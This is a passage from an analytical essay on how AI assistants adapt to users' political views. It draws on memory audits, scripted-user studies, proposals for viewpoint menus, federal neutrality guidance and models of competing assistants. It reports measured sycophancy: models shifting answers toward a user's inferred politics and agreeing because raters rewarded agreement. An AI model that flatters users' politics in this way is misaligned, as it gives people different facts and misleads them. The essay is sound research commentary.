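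ChatGPT can also carry a user's views from one conversation to the next. It saves some statements as memories, draws on past chats, and lets users write custom instructions that apply to every chat. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to give new accounts a political history. When they typed four short opinions, such as that abortion should be legal, up to ten times, ChatGPT saved nothing to memory. But after eight messages of reasons and replies about abortion, it saved a paragraph about the user's support for abortion rights. It then saved views on diversity programmes and gun control after one sentence each. In the account with Republican opinions, it saved nothing after eleven messages in favour of gun rights.

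The researchers then opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers to the Republican persona used "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic one used "democracy" and "global" more often. The study was small and tested only GPT-4o, and the researchers judged most of the differences by reading the answers. Still, it suggests that an opinion about abortion can affect answers on subjects the user has never discussed, and that users can't easily predict which of their remarks will have this effect.

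Joan also reveals her politics by how she asks. A model may infer as much from her word for a treatment, or from a complaint at the start of her question, as from a saved memory.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, attributes a model's tendency to lean towards the user after picking up a cue to the human ratings that companies use in training. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the person asking, so the model learns to agree. Beyond a certain point, more of this training makes answers worse by the standard the ratings were meant to capture.

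In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI hadn't set out to flatter people's politics, but an assistant can end up doing so without the company intending it.

### Memory on and memory off

The best evidence from real accounts comes from Princeton's CITP. In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, its 160 participants installed a browser extension that sent each election question to ChatGPT four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Repeating the question under each setting let the researchers measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same. Two AI models from different companies then scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which answers had used memory.

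With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's party, which is a little under a tenth of a point on that scale. The answer with memory leaned at least a point further towards the participant's party than the answer without memory in 19 percent of comparisons, but the reverse was true in 14 percent. Answers to Democrats and Republicans moved 0.19 standard deviations apart, although the Republican shift alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

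The tone and the politics of the cited sources didn't change noticeably, so the slant seems to come from emphasis. When memory was turned on, the share of answers to Democratic users that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56 to 48 percent, a sign of changed emphasis that doesn't depend on AI judges.

Princeton CITP repeated the experiment with 167 users about a week after the vote and found a pull of 0.08 standard deviations towards the user's party, which fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both sets of results are preliminary.

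These effects are much smaller than the lean in the answers that all users received. On the news questions that appeared in both rounds, answers averaged about 0.9 points towards the Democratic side, roughly ten times the pull towards the user's own party. That lean may reflect news that was worse for one party that month, or the judges' own leanings. But a typical Republican with memory on evidently still got answers much like those a Democrat got.

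The effect on some people may be larger than the average. At the end of each session in the first round, participants asked ChatGPT what it knew about them, and for 41 percent it reported past conversations about politics, elections or government. If memory affected only those people's answers, the effect on them would have been about 0.24 standard deviations (0.10 ÷ 0.41). This figure is only illustrative, because ChatGPT may also guess someone's politics from a job or a hobby. The share with reported political conversations was 50 percent in the second round, and it will probably rise as people keep their accounts through more elections.

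Joan couldn't discover any of this by herself. On questions about local election news, two answers differed by a point or more 24 percent of the time with the same memory setting and 38 percent of the time with different settings. If she compared one answer with memory and one without, she would learn very little from a difference between them.

### Audits with scripted users

Studies with simulated users have found much more adaptation. In *AI Pandering* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, language models played people with various political outlooks and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, most strongly when that view was extreme. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different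 degrees of confidence in the same facts. The last finding is the most troubling for Joan and Pete. They could live with hearing different moral arguments, but if Joan hears that a figure for regret is solid and Pete hears that it is doubtful, they will have trouble even starting a conversation.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording by asking ten models political questions in matched pairs that differed only in a loaded term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2 percent for the three closed ones, whose makers don't publish the parameters.

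The figure for closed models comes mostly from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. When the models had to pick from a five-point scale, it reversed its position in 20.9 percent of pairs, while the Claude and Gemini models did so in less than 1 percent. Reversals were rarer when models answered in their own words, at 9.8 percent for the open models and 1.2 percent for the closed ones. People normally read answers in prose, so these lower figures are probably closer to what they encounter.

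Assumptions built into a question changed answers more than loaded terms did. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues began some immigration questions with the premise that immigration puts pressure on public services, and others with the premise that it contributes to economic growth. Across all topics, opposing premises moved answers by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for loaded terms. Some of this shift is reasonable, because a person asked about crowded hospitals would also talk about them.

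When the researchers instead supplied a short biography of the user, a liberal and a conservative got answers between 0.61 and 1.48 points apart, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. That is some comfort to people who fear that models stereotype users by age or race, but politics did affect the answers, and Joan is likely to reveal hers.

Timoneda had scripted users reveal their views in ordinary conversation instead. He ran 7,500 conversations with six models, in which the users differed only in a randomly assigned outlook. In the abortion conversations, the user chatted for seven messages, revealing her views along the way, then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges placed each answer that took a position on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Four of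 the models took a position often enough to show a range:

| Model | Share of answers that took no position | Lowest average for any group of users | Highest average for any group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |

GPT-5.5 told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and gave strong conservatives an answer closer to a compromise. The answers from DeepSeek's model moved almost from one end of the scale to the other, but the model seldom took a position. Gemma, an open model from Google, never took one. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else, and some of the positions it gave conservatives were liberal.

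Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it lays out both sides without choosing one. By Mill's standard such an answer might be the most useful one, so a high number in the table's first column isn't a fault in itself. The problem with Claude is that users on one side got a verdict far more often than users on the other, and nobody could see that difference from a single conversation.

All six models adapted to the user's taste when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza. They are therefore able to adapt on abortion too, and Timoneda concludes that their restraint there reflects company policy. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position for every user. Grok was the exception and accommodated climate sceptics the most. It also applied what it had learned about a user's view of abortion to gun control, which the user hadn't mentioned.

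A company can change how its assistant adapts to users' politics without announcing it. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while the newer Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. The average position hardly moved between the versions, so a test that reported only the average would have missed the change.

### Why real and scripted users get such different results

An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation and convergence in up to 90 percent of conversations can be compatible findings, because the first measures how far a chatbot moved and the second counts how often. An assistant that shifted by a twentieth of a point towards its user in nine conversations out of ten would look harmless by the first measure and alarming by the second.

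The scripted users were also far more political than most people. They talked about the disputed subject from the start, and Timoneda's users then demanded a verdict within minutes of revealing their views. In the real accounts, a remark about abortion might be months old and surrounded by chats about recipes and cover letters. Timoneda and Macmillan-Scott's team also tested bare models, without the instructions that a company adds to the product it ships.

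OpenAI's election measures probably don't explain why the personalization effect in the Princeton audit was small. Before the vote, 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information. A week later none did, yet personalization was about the same.

Participants in the Princeton study, however, all sent questions that the researchers had written, so their own wording couldn't affect the answers. The comparison answers also weren't entirely impersonal, because a model can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off. In everyday use, loaded words and premises add to any effect of memory. The Princeton figure is therefore probably too low for someone who asks in her own words, while the figures from the scripted audits are too high for the average user. Joan, who raises medical transition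 every few weeks and always calls it experimenting on children, may be more like the scripted users. Pete would be more like the Princeton participants if he asked once a year and otherwise wanted help with his taxes.

Neither kind of audit shows how the adapted answers affect people. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues don't claim that assistants leave their users with a narrower range of views than social media does, because they didn't compare the two.

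### Tailored messages that made people more accurate

An assistant can adapt to a person without agreeing with her. For *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) asked 1,265 people around the time of the 2024 presidential election to rate how much they believed statements about subjects such as immigration and inflation. Some participants then saw three other people's ratings and reasons, while the rest saw two other people's and a message from a bot. Everyone could then revise their rating.

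The bot had the correct answer about whether the statement was true. A separate program used the participant's profile to predict which news sources and what style of argument she preferred. The bot then drew on a database of more than 70,000 articles from ten outlets across the political range and wrote its case in that style. People with a bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 for the others.

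Participants also chose whom to follow in the next round. Seventy percent followed the bot at least once, and people with a bot tended to follow other participants whose beliefs were more accurate. So a tailored adviser can lead people to follow better-informed peers, whereas in an echo chamber it would do the opposite.

The comparison group had an extra person rather than an untailored bot, though, so Proma and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from tailoring and how much simply from receiving correct information. They also warn that a bot without the same safeguards could spread false beliefs in the same way.

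This bot adapted its style and choice of sources, but didn't change its verdict to please anyone. An assistant could do the same with the evidence on regret by starting from a source Joan trusts and telling her the same thing it tells Pete. It's harder to see how this would work for her moral question of whether a 15-year-old can consent, because nobody can give the bot a correct answer. The nearest equivalent would be to give both of them the same considerations, explained in terms familiar to each.

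### Choosing a viewpoint openly

Andrew Hall's *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* begins with the question that divides Joan and Pete. A user asks whether the law should restrict gender-affirming care for minors, then pushes the assistant to say what he, specifically, should think. An assistant that adapts without telling him looks through his history, sees that he cares about trans inclusion, and gives him the best case against restriction. He never hears that some treatments may do harm or that several European countries have tightened their rules. Hall thinks the assistant should instead ask which point of view he wants, so that he deliberately chooses any slant in the answer.

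Hall sketches three designs. In one, the assistant answers normally and then invites the user to read a deeper analysis from a named political viewpoint. Another puts answers from different viewpoints side by side. The third is a marketplace of personas, where the user chooses a viewpoint from a menu before the political conversation starts. Hall also built a rough prototype with Google's Gemini. It first gives a neutral answer, using instructions based on those that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give their own assistants. It then offers a list of personas, each a page of instructions with suggested reading.

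Hall discloses that he receives consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta makes an assistant, so it has an interest in what people consider responsible design. His proposal doesn't obviously serve that interest, since he expects explicit choices to annoy users and wants companies to measure how much less they would use the product, but he still works for the industry he is advising.

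The designs differ in how well they would address Mill's concerns. Side-by-side answers show Pete's reasons to Joan whether or not she asks for them. With an invitation or a menu, she can pick the conservative viewpoint every time, which is still selective exposure even though the viewpoint is labeled. Hall's working version is better in this respect than a menu alone, because Joan reads the neutral answer before she can choose a slanted one.

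### The federal rule on neutral models

A week before Hall wrote, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance on the same problem. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), tells federal agencies how to carry out the executive order against "woke AI". Language models that agencies buy must be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

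The exception clearly covers Hall's menu. If a civil servant asks for the libertarian case against a regulation, she has prompted the slant, and if the screen labels the answer as libertarian, she can see the slant. A hidden instruction to favour one party would break the rule. It is less clear whether the exception covers an assistant that adapts to what it remembers about a user. A company could argue that she prompted the slant by mentioning her politics months earlier, even if she has forgotten doing so. If a model leans towards its users' views because raters liked agreeable answers, the developer may not have intentionally built in any judgment.

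Hall reads the guidance as encouraging companies to infer what users want. The memo doesn't require this, and its wording is at least as compatible with letting users choose by pressing a button.

The memo applies only to models that agencies buy, so it doesn't regulate what companies sell to Joan at home. A company might decide to build one neutral default for the government and everyone else, but only for its own convenience. The memo exempts national security systems, although it encourages them to comply where practicable. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers, and they may ask for more, including test results on bias and the instructions that shape a model's answers. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

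### Problems with a menu

Hall concedes that people may rarely accept an invitation to read another viewpoint, in which case offering one won't solve much. Everyone would have to deal with a menu, even though most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Side-by-side answers avoid both problems but double the reading, and somebody still has to decide which two viewpoints to show for each question.

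Labels can also misrepresent the people they describe. Hall sees "a thin line between a genuine, respectful persona and a caricature", and a model whose training leans left might write a conservative persona that conservatives wouldn't recognize. He suggests that companies let political groups help write the personas or let outside groups publish their own. That would make the personas more authentic, and Pete's case would come from people who believe it, as Mill wanted. But a group that writes its own persona can have it disparage outsiders, and then the menu would include echo chambers in Nguyen's sense.

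Even an accurate label may not fit any particular user. One reader of Hall's post asked why the menu didn't include old-school Republican, social democrat or green, and wanted users to be able to describe themselves in their own words. Johnson, the West Virginia voter, would have had the same complaint. He usually votes Republican, but not always, and he is on the left on refugees. His long explanation to ChatGPT was more accurate than any menu option could be, and because he wrote it himself, he knew what the assistant was basing its answers on.

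If the assistant remembers a user's choice of viewpoint, that choice can create a new filter bubble. Joan might pick a conservative viewpoint for a question about medical transition. A year later, having forgotten the setting, she might ask about prison sentences, on which she has no settled opinion, and get a conservative answer. Hall himself asks how often users should have to renew their choice and how they would remember what they had picked. The audits make the problem look more serious, because a stated ideology affected models' answers much more than any other fact about the user, and choosing "conservative" tells the model the user's ideology. The safest rule would be for the choice to expire after each question and for every slanted answer to be labeled with its viewpoint.

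A menu doesn't stop quiet adaptation either. If Joan asks her question in loaded words, the answer labeled "neutral" may already lean toward her views, and the label would make her trust it more. A company that adopted Hall's proposal would also have to check that its neutral answers stay the same when the user's wording or the assistant's memory of the user changes.

### What a warning label does to persuasion

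Visible slant also has a drawback, because people listen differently once they know about it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a ChatGPT model instructed to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

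Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and a quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The other half read that ChatGPT's training material leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of that group also read true facts about Sam Altman's political donations and statements, and saw a photograph of him beside a politician from the party they opposed, either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

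Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28 percent (the plausible range is 16 to 40 percent). The share of people who completely gave up the belief was 34.4 percent without a warning and 22.1 percent with the strongest warning. The even-handed warning had no measurable effect, so the general disclaimers that companies print under their products probably don't change much.

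DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who saw the strongest warning about a chatbot's bias wrote more and argued back more. They seemed to be defending their side, and they were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. The researchers had expected that people might stop paying attention to a chatbot they considered biased.

Under open choice, then, Joan would probably discount an answer labelled progressive, including the parts that were correct. In the experiment the chatbot was arguing for the expert view, so the warning mostly helped people keep mistaken beliefs. If the chatbot had been spreading falsehoods, the same suspicion might have been useful. Most of the persuasive effect remained even with the strongest warning, which is consistent with He, Horne and Nevo's finding that people accept many corrections from a bot on the other side.

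The experiment didn't test a label saying that an assistant leans the user's way, which is the label Joan would see most often. The label might make her watch for one-sided facts, or she might take it as a recommendation. Hall wants companies to compare how much people learn from quiet personalization and from open choice. They could test the label's effect at the same time by showing people identical answers with and without it.

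## One shared moral default compared with several separate ones

Suppose a market where people choose assistants by their values turns out as its critics fear. Joan chooses the conservative assistant, Pete chooses the progressive one, and each hears less from the other side. The last premise of the critics' worry is that this is no better than everyone using the same assistant. Whether that is true depends on what the shared assistant would be like, and on whether we count the views that exist in a society or the views each person hears.

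### Variety across a society and within one person's experience

A single shared assistant might explain three positions on medical transition for minors: a ban, treatment only within clinical trials, and leaving the decision to families and doctors. Every user would hear all three. If three assistants replaced it, and each explained two positions that the others did not, the number of positions available across society would double to six, but each user would hear only two.

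People who fear a moral monoculture mostly care about variety across society, whereas Mill's demand that people hear their opponents for themselves concerns what each person hears. A legislature can draw on six positions if its members use different assistants and then argue with each other, even if no member started with more than two. Someone who asks their assistant a question at home doesn't get that benefit.

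### How many people would use an assistant that leans against them

Sorting could substantially change what people hear. As a rough calculation, suppose a population is half liberal and half conservative, and each person uses one assistant. If everyone uses the same left-leaning assistant, it leans against the conservative half of the population. If a right-leaning assistant is also available and everyone picks the one that matches their politics, nobody uses an assistant that leans against them.

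People don't sort themselves that neatly. In the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, 11.2 percent of liberals and 35.8 percent of conservatives picked the bot from the other side. If people chose assistants at the same rates, the share using one that leaned against them would be

(11.2 + 35.8) / 2 = 23.5 percent.

If 80 percent of the remaining 76.5 percent also consulted the opposing assistant, the total would be 23.5 + 0.8 × 76.5 = 84.7 percent.

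| Share of the remaining users who also consult the opposing assistant | Share of everyone who uses an assistant that leans against them |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% |
| 20% | 38.8% |
| 34.6% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 61.8% |
| 80% | 84.7% |

So the two-assistant market matches the exposure from the single left-leaning assistant once about a third of the remaining users also consult the opposing one. With the single assistant, all conservatives and no liberals use a product that leans against them. With two assistants and nobody using both, 35.8 percent of conservatives and 11.2 percent of liberals do.

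The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, close to the share of Awan and colleagues' respondents who had used at least two assistants for any purpose. The calculation leaves out moderates, and its choice rates come from an experiment that offered no neutral bot. It also counts someone who opens the opposing assistant once a year the same as someone who opens it daily. The people who would benefit most from using more than one assistant may be the least likely to do so. In an essay carried by the online learning site Fathom, Cass Sunstein warns that the people most likely to filter out opposing views are usually the ones who most need to hear them.

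Treating people as consistently liberal or conservative is another simplification, and it makes sorting look worse than it is. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on a random four of 20 disputed issues. Many gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main division between liberals and conservatives. Joan's conservative assistant may therefore lean towards the side she opposes on the death penalty.

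A slanted answer may also fail to make a good argument for its side. If Joan asks a progressive assistant about medical transition, the answer may take Pete's conclusion for granted and never mention the reasons that might trouble her. Even good evidence has less effect when it is unwelcome. Among the people who chose their own bot in He and colleagues' experiment, trust in a false headline fell less when the headline suited their politics. The 84.7 percent is therefore the share of people who would have a chance to hear the other side's case from an assistant, and fewer would actually hear it.

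### Mistakes that everyone makes at once

In the 1920s many educated Americans thought it right to sterilize people they considered unfit, and the Catholic Church was one of the few large institutions that objected. If everyone had used one assistant that reflected respectable opinion, it would probably have defended sterilization to all of them. A separate Catholic assistant would have presented the objection to at least some people.

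Suppose any assistant has a 20 percent chance of being wrong about a given moral question. With one shared assistant, there is a 20 percent chance that everyone gets the wrong answer. With five equally popular assistants that make their mistakes independently, 20 percent of users still get the wrong answer on average, but the chance that all of them do is only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. Having separate assistants therefore makes it more likely that some users will have the right answer and can object to the wrong one.

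Real assistants don't make their mistakes independently, because they learn from much of the same text. The calculation also leaves out that people who are already wrong about a question tend to choose an assistant that is wrong in the same way, so the users who most need a correction are the least likely to get one. Other assistants still give the right answer, but someone has to bring it to these users.

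Separate assistants have another advantage, which doesn't depend on who is right. Andrew Hall told Harrison that offering models with different political views lowers the stakes, because "you have a choice and you feel less coerced." Joan could value that choice even if she never switched. But Hall also asked whether it is good or bad that an assistant chosen for its values "only tells you things you already believe."

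### Like-minded groups that develop a view

Sunstein, best known in this debate for warning about group polarization, also thinks that like-minded people sometimes benefit from talking mostly among themselves, which he calls enclave deliberation. In *Going to Extremes* (2009), he discusses ideas that women in China seldom raised in larger groups when many men were present, and that later played a large role in Chinese society. He thinks members of many other groups, including African Americans and religious conservatives, also silence themselves at times, which deprives everyone else of information. Enclaves let such people develop positions that general debate would have suppressed. Some of those positions will be extreme, but as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Pointing at the Wrong Villain* notes, Sunstein grants that the abolitionists were extreme for their time.

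An assistant that starts from a minority's own values could help its members think through their views. For example, members of an Orthodox Jewish community might want to work out what their law implies about screening embryos before they defend a position to outsiders. An assistant that starts from that law would help them more than one that keeps returning to what most bioethicists think. Similarly, a trans teenager in a conservative town might want an assistant that doesn't keep raising Joan's arguments.

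*Deliberative Trouble?* (Sunstein, 2000) describes enclave deliberation as both a safeguard against injustice and a source of social fragmentation and potential danger to stability. But like-minded groups don't always polarize. According to the wiki article *Group polarization*, *Deliberative Democracy and Inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) found no evidence of polarization in the enclaves it studied. The paper's subtitle gives "two cheers" for enclaves among the disempowered.

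What people read may matter too. Sunstein notes that the political scientist James Fishkin's discussion groups don't systematically polarize, and he credits the setting, in which organizers give participants material containing competing claims. The maker of a religious assistant could borrow this method, though Fishkin's groups aren't enclaves, by including the objections that believers will eventually have to answer.

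In an enclave, however, people in a common situation tell each other things that none of them had put into words before. Joan and her assistant are not an enclave, because the assistant gives her an outlook that a company has already written down. If many conservatives develop their views this way, they may end up with the company's idea of conservatism rather than their own.

### Keeping a rival idea alive for long enough

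Philosophers of science have a related argument for letting groups work separately for a while. Zollman (2007) simulated a community of scientists and found that in some contexts it was more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results, but took longer to reach the right conclusion.

In an invented example, doctors know that an old treatment works half the time. A new one works 60 percent of the time, but they don't know that yet. If all the doctors watch the same first ten patients, there is about a 17 percent chance that the new treatment helps four or fewer. In that case they go back to the old treatment, and nobody learns that the new one is better. If two separate groups each try it on ten patients of their own, the chance that both give up is under 3 percent. But there is a 28 percent chance that one group gives up and the other carries on, and they then disagree until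 they compare results.

Zollman uses the term "transient diversity" for disagreement that lasts long enough to save a good idea and then ends. His historical example is research on peptic ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it only in the 1980s. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) finds that limiting the information scientists get, or giving them extreme beliefs at the start, can keep a community from settling too early. With both together, the scientists never reach agreement. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman calls the resulting diversity "too stable" and says the community does worse than with only one.

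A value-sorted market could easily both limit what people hear, as Joan's assistant does, and attract people with firm opinions, since those who choose an assistant for its politics tend to have them already. Even without that combination, diversity has a drawback. Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the arrangements that produce diversity can also stop scientists from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

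Moral disagreements are also harder to resolve than disagreements about what causes ulcers. Some American states restrict medical transition for minors and others allow it, so Joan and Pete can both see the results. But Joan may count every later regret as a serious harm, while Pete counts every year of delay as one, so the same results could make each of them more confident. Rival assistants may preserve a good moral idea, but they don't provide a way to get it widely accepted.

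### Losing a source that both sides trust

When Joan and Pete use the same assistant, they can settle some disputes by asking it. If it gives them both the same figure for how many patients regret treatment, they can go on to argue about how much regret is acceptable. With separate assistants, each can counter the other's figure with a different one, and they may spend the whole conversation arguing about which assistant to trust.

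Stray and colleagues want neutral assistants partly because they would rather have one source that everyone trusts than have hostile groups each trust a different, conflicting source. They argue that a society needs a number of widely used assistants that people on all sides trust. They don't think every assistant has to be neutral, and they accept that there are good arguments for assistants built for advocacy.

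Separate assistants could make that trust harder to build. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests that Joan would discount a correction from Pete's assistant even if the correction was right. A shared assistant would avoid this only if both sides trusted it, and a left-leaning one might already have lost Joan's trust.

### What competition between slanted companies can guarantee

Two game theory papers offer hope that users might do well in a market where no company shares their interests. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026, first appeared in 2025) consider a user who must make a decision and several companies whose assistants know things she doesn't. Each company wants to influence what she does.

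Their central assumption is that some weighted average of the companies' preferences comes close to the user's own. If u(a, y) is the value to her of taking action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) is the value to company i, there must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every possible state of the facts. Here c is a constant and ε is the largest allowed error. All the values lie between 0 and 1.

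For example, suppose a doctor consults two assistants, each sponsored by a different drug company. Both companies want her patients to recover, but each also favors its own drug over its rival's, and these biases are equally strong. Averaging the companies' preferences cancels the biases and leaves the doctor's own preferences, which neither company shares exactly.

In one version of the game, each company first commits to how its assistant will behave. The user then tries them all and picks the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing its assistant alone, she gets at least what a perfectly loyal assistant would give her, minus 2ε. The proof is short:

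1. Suppose she is getting less than that. Any company could then offer her the perfectly loyal assistant, and she would choose it.
2. In equilibrium no company gains by doing so, which means that each company likes the present outcome at least as much.
3. The weighted average of the companies' preferences must then also favour the present outcome, or at least not count against it.
4. But that average is within ε of her own preferences, so she can't be losing more than 2ε, which contradicts the first step.

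If ε is 0.05, she would lose at most 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. Two further results apply to a user who consults all the assistants before deciding, but they require extra conditions on what the assistants know and can tell her.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether suitable averages exist. They had a language model judge 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and reworded its instructions 100 times to produce imperfect copies. The best weighted average of the copies had about half the error of the best single copy. This test used a model in place of a real person, but a weighted combination of nine models also came closer to individual people's real survey answers than any single model did. These tests support the assumption about preferences, but they don't show that companies compete in the way the theory requires. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly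 stylized.

The second paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), allows for many users who want different things. If companies can tailor their assistants to each user, a similar assumption guarantees that every user does nearly as well as they would with a loyal assistant that had only the information the companies have in common. If each company has to give everyone the same assistant, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose one company would like to inform Joan but cares more about keeping Pete uninformed, while its rival has the opposite priorities. With tailored assistants, the first company informs Joan and the second informs Pete. If each company has a single public assistant, both may prefer to reveal nothing, which leaves Joan and Pete uninformed. The paper proves that a stronger assumption can restore the guarantee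 for untailored assistants. It assumes that the companies' preferences are weighted combinations of the users' preferences and that the companies can reveal everything they know.

These results are a serious argument for a market with many different assistants, and even for the personalization that looked dangerous in the audits. They also give some reason to expect that users would hear unwelcome answers to factual questions. If Joan wants to decide well whether to support her daughter's treatment, a loyal assistant would tell her about studies that count against her view.

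But the theorems are about how well assistants serve the preferences that users already have. If Joan would rather feel certain than be well informed, the loyal assistant is the one that makes her feel certain. If she thinks that a 15-year-old can't consent to treatment, the theory treats this as part of what she wants and doesn't account for the possibility that she is mistaken. In the mathematics, a company gains nothing from her understanding Pete better. In the version where she picks a single assistant, she doesn't talk to the others again.

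The theorems also assume that she can tell which assistant serves her best and draw the right conclusions from what it tells her. Rathje and colleagues' participants didn't manage this, since they considered sycophantic bots unbiased. Both papers could be right about competition, and Joan and Pete could still end up in separate camps, satisfied with their assistants.

### Refusals when people can switch

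Competition between assistants also helps people get around justified refusals. If an assistant writes a speech for Pete's side but refuses to write one for Joan's, Joan can get hers from a rival, which corrects for the first assistant's slant. But someone who is refused a threatening letter to a doctor at a gender clinic can go to a rival just as easily. That refusal protects the doctor, who has no say in which assistant the person uses.

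Suppose each of five assistants refuses such a request 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. Someone who asks only one gets help 10 percent of the time, but someone who tries all five gets help 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If one company advertises that its assistant never refuses, the others' caution makes hardly any difference to anyone who knows about that assistant.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* treats a company's refusal policy as one part of how its assistant behaves, and it measures success only by the user's interests, without counting harm to anyone else. Its theorem guarantees a user good service if some weighted average of the companies' preferences matches the user's. If every company opposes harassment, no weighted average will match a harasser's preferences, and the guarantee doesn't apply. But if even one company shares the harasser's aim, it can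 be given all the weight, and the theorem then guarantees the harasser good service.

A single shared assistant would protect the doctor better, though not completely, since people can reword a request or run an open model on their own computers. A legal minimum for all assistants would help with threats, which nearly everyone opposes, but it would help less when people disagree about who needs protection. Suppose a teacher wants help writing a letter to tell parents that their child is using a different name at school. Pete's assistant might refuse, to protect the child, while Joan's might help on the grounds that the parents have a right to know. The teacher can use whichever assistant will write the letter, so in practice the more permissive policy determines whether he gets help.

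### One assistant that presents several views

The comparison so far has mostly been with a shared assistant that leans one way. A shared assistant could instead give every user the main arguments on each side. Joan would then read Pete's reasons without choosing a viewpoint from a menu or opening a second product.

Stray and colleagues tested how people would receive such answers. They count an answer as neutral if both sides approve of it equally and as much as possible. More exactly, they discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other, then pick the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. They took questions from real Reddit posts, many of them heated, and had participants rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Balanced answers had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the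 trade-offs. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Both cases | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |

On average, people's approval was less than 10 percent lower for a balanced answer than for one that took their side. Ratings of fairness differed by 2 percent or less. If these ratings predict what people would use, a balanced assistant could keep most partisans, and the market wouldn't need to divide by values. But choosing a product may be different from rating an answer, as the fact-checking experiment suggested. Approval also fell much more than average on some issues. When the answer included the other side, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion, and liberals'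 approval fell by 14 percent on moving money from the police to social services. People who choose an assistant for its values may care most about these issues.

Separate assistants would probably leave most people hearing less from their opponents than a good balanced assistant would, so the last premise is plausible. It is much weaker if the shared assistant leans liberal. With separate assistants, even moderate use of more than one would then let more people hear the other side, and liberals would no longer be the only group with an assistant that agrees with them.

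A balanced assistant can also give balanced answers to questions that don't deserve them. One participant complained about an answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". That person may just have disliked the other side, but such complaints are sometimes right. An assistant that sought equal approval from Americans in 1850 would have had to treat slaveholders' views with respect. Stray and colleagues limit the danger by using questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and leaving out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Joan and Pete's dispute contains both kinds, and an answer could present a weak study and a strong one as two sides of a debate. Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea" and that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh people's impressions of slant. Harrison notes that a neutral stance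 can also reinforce the status quo.

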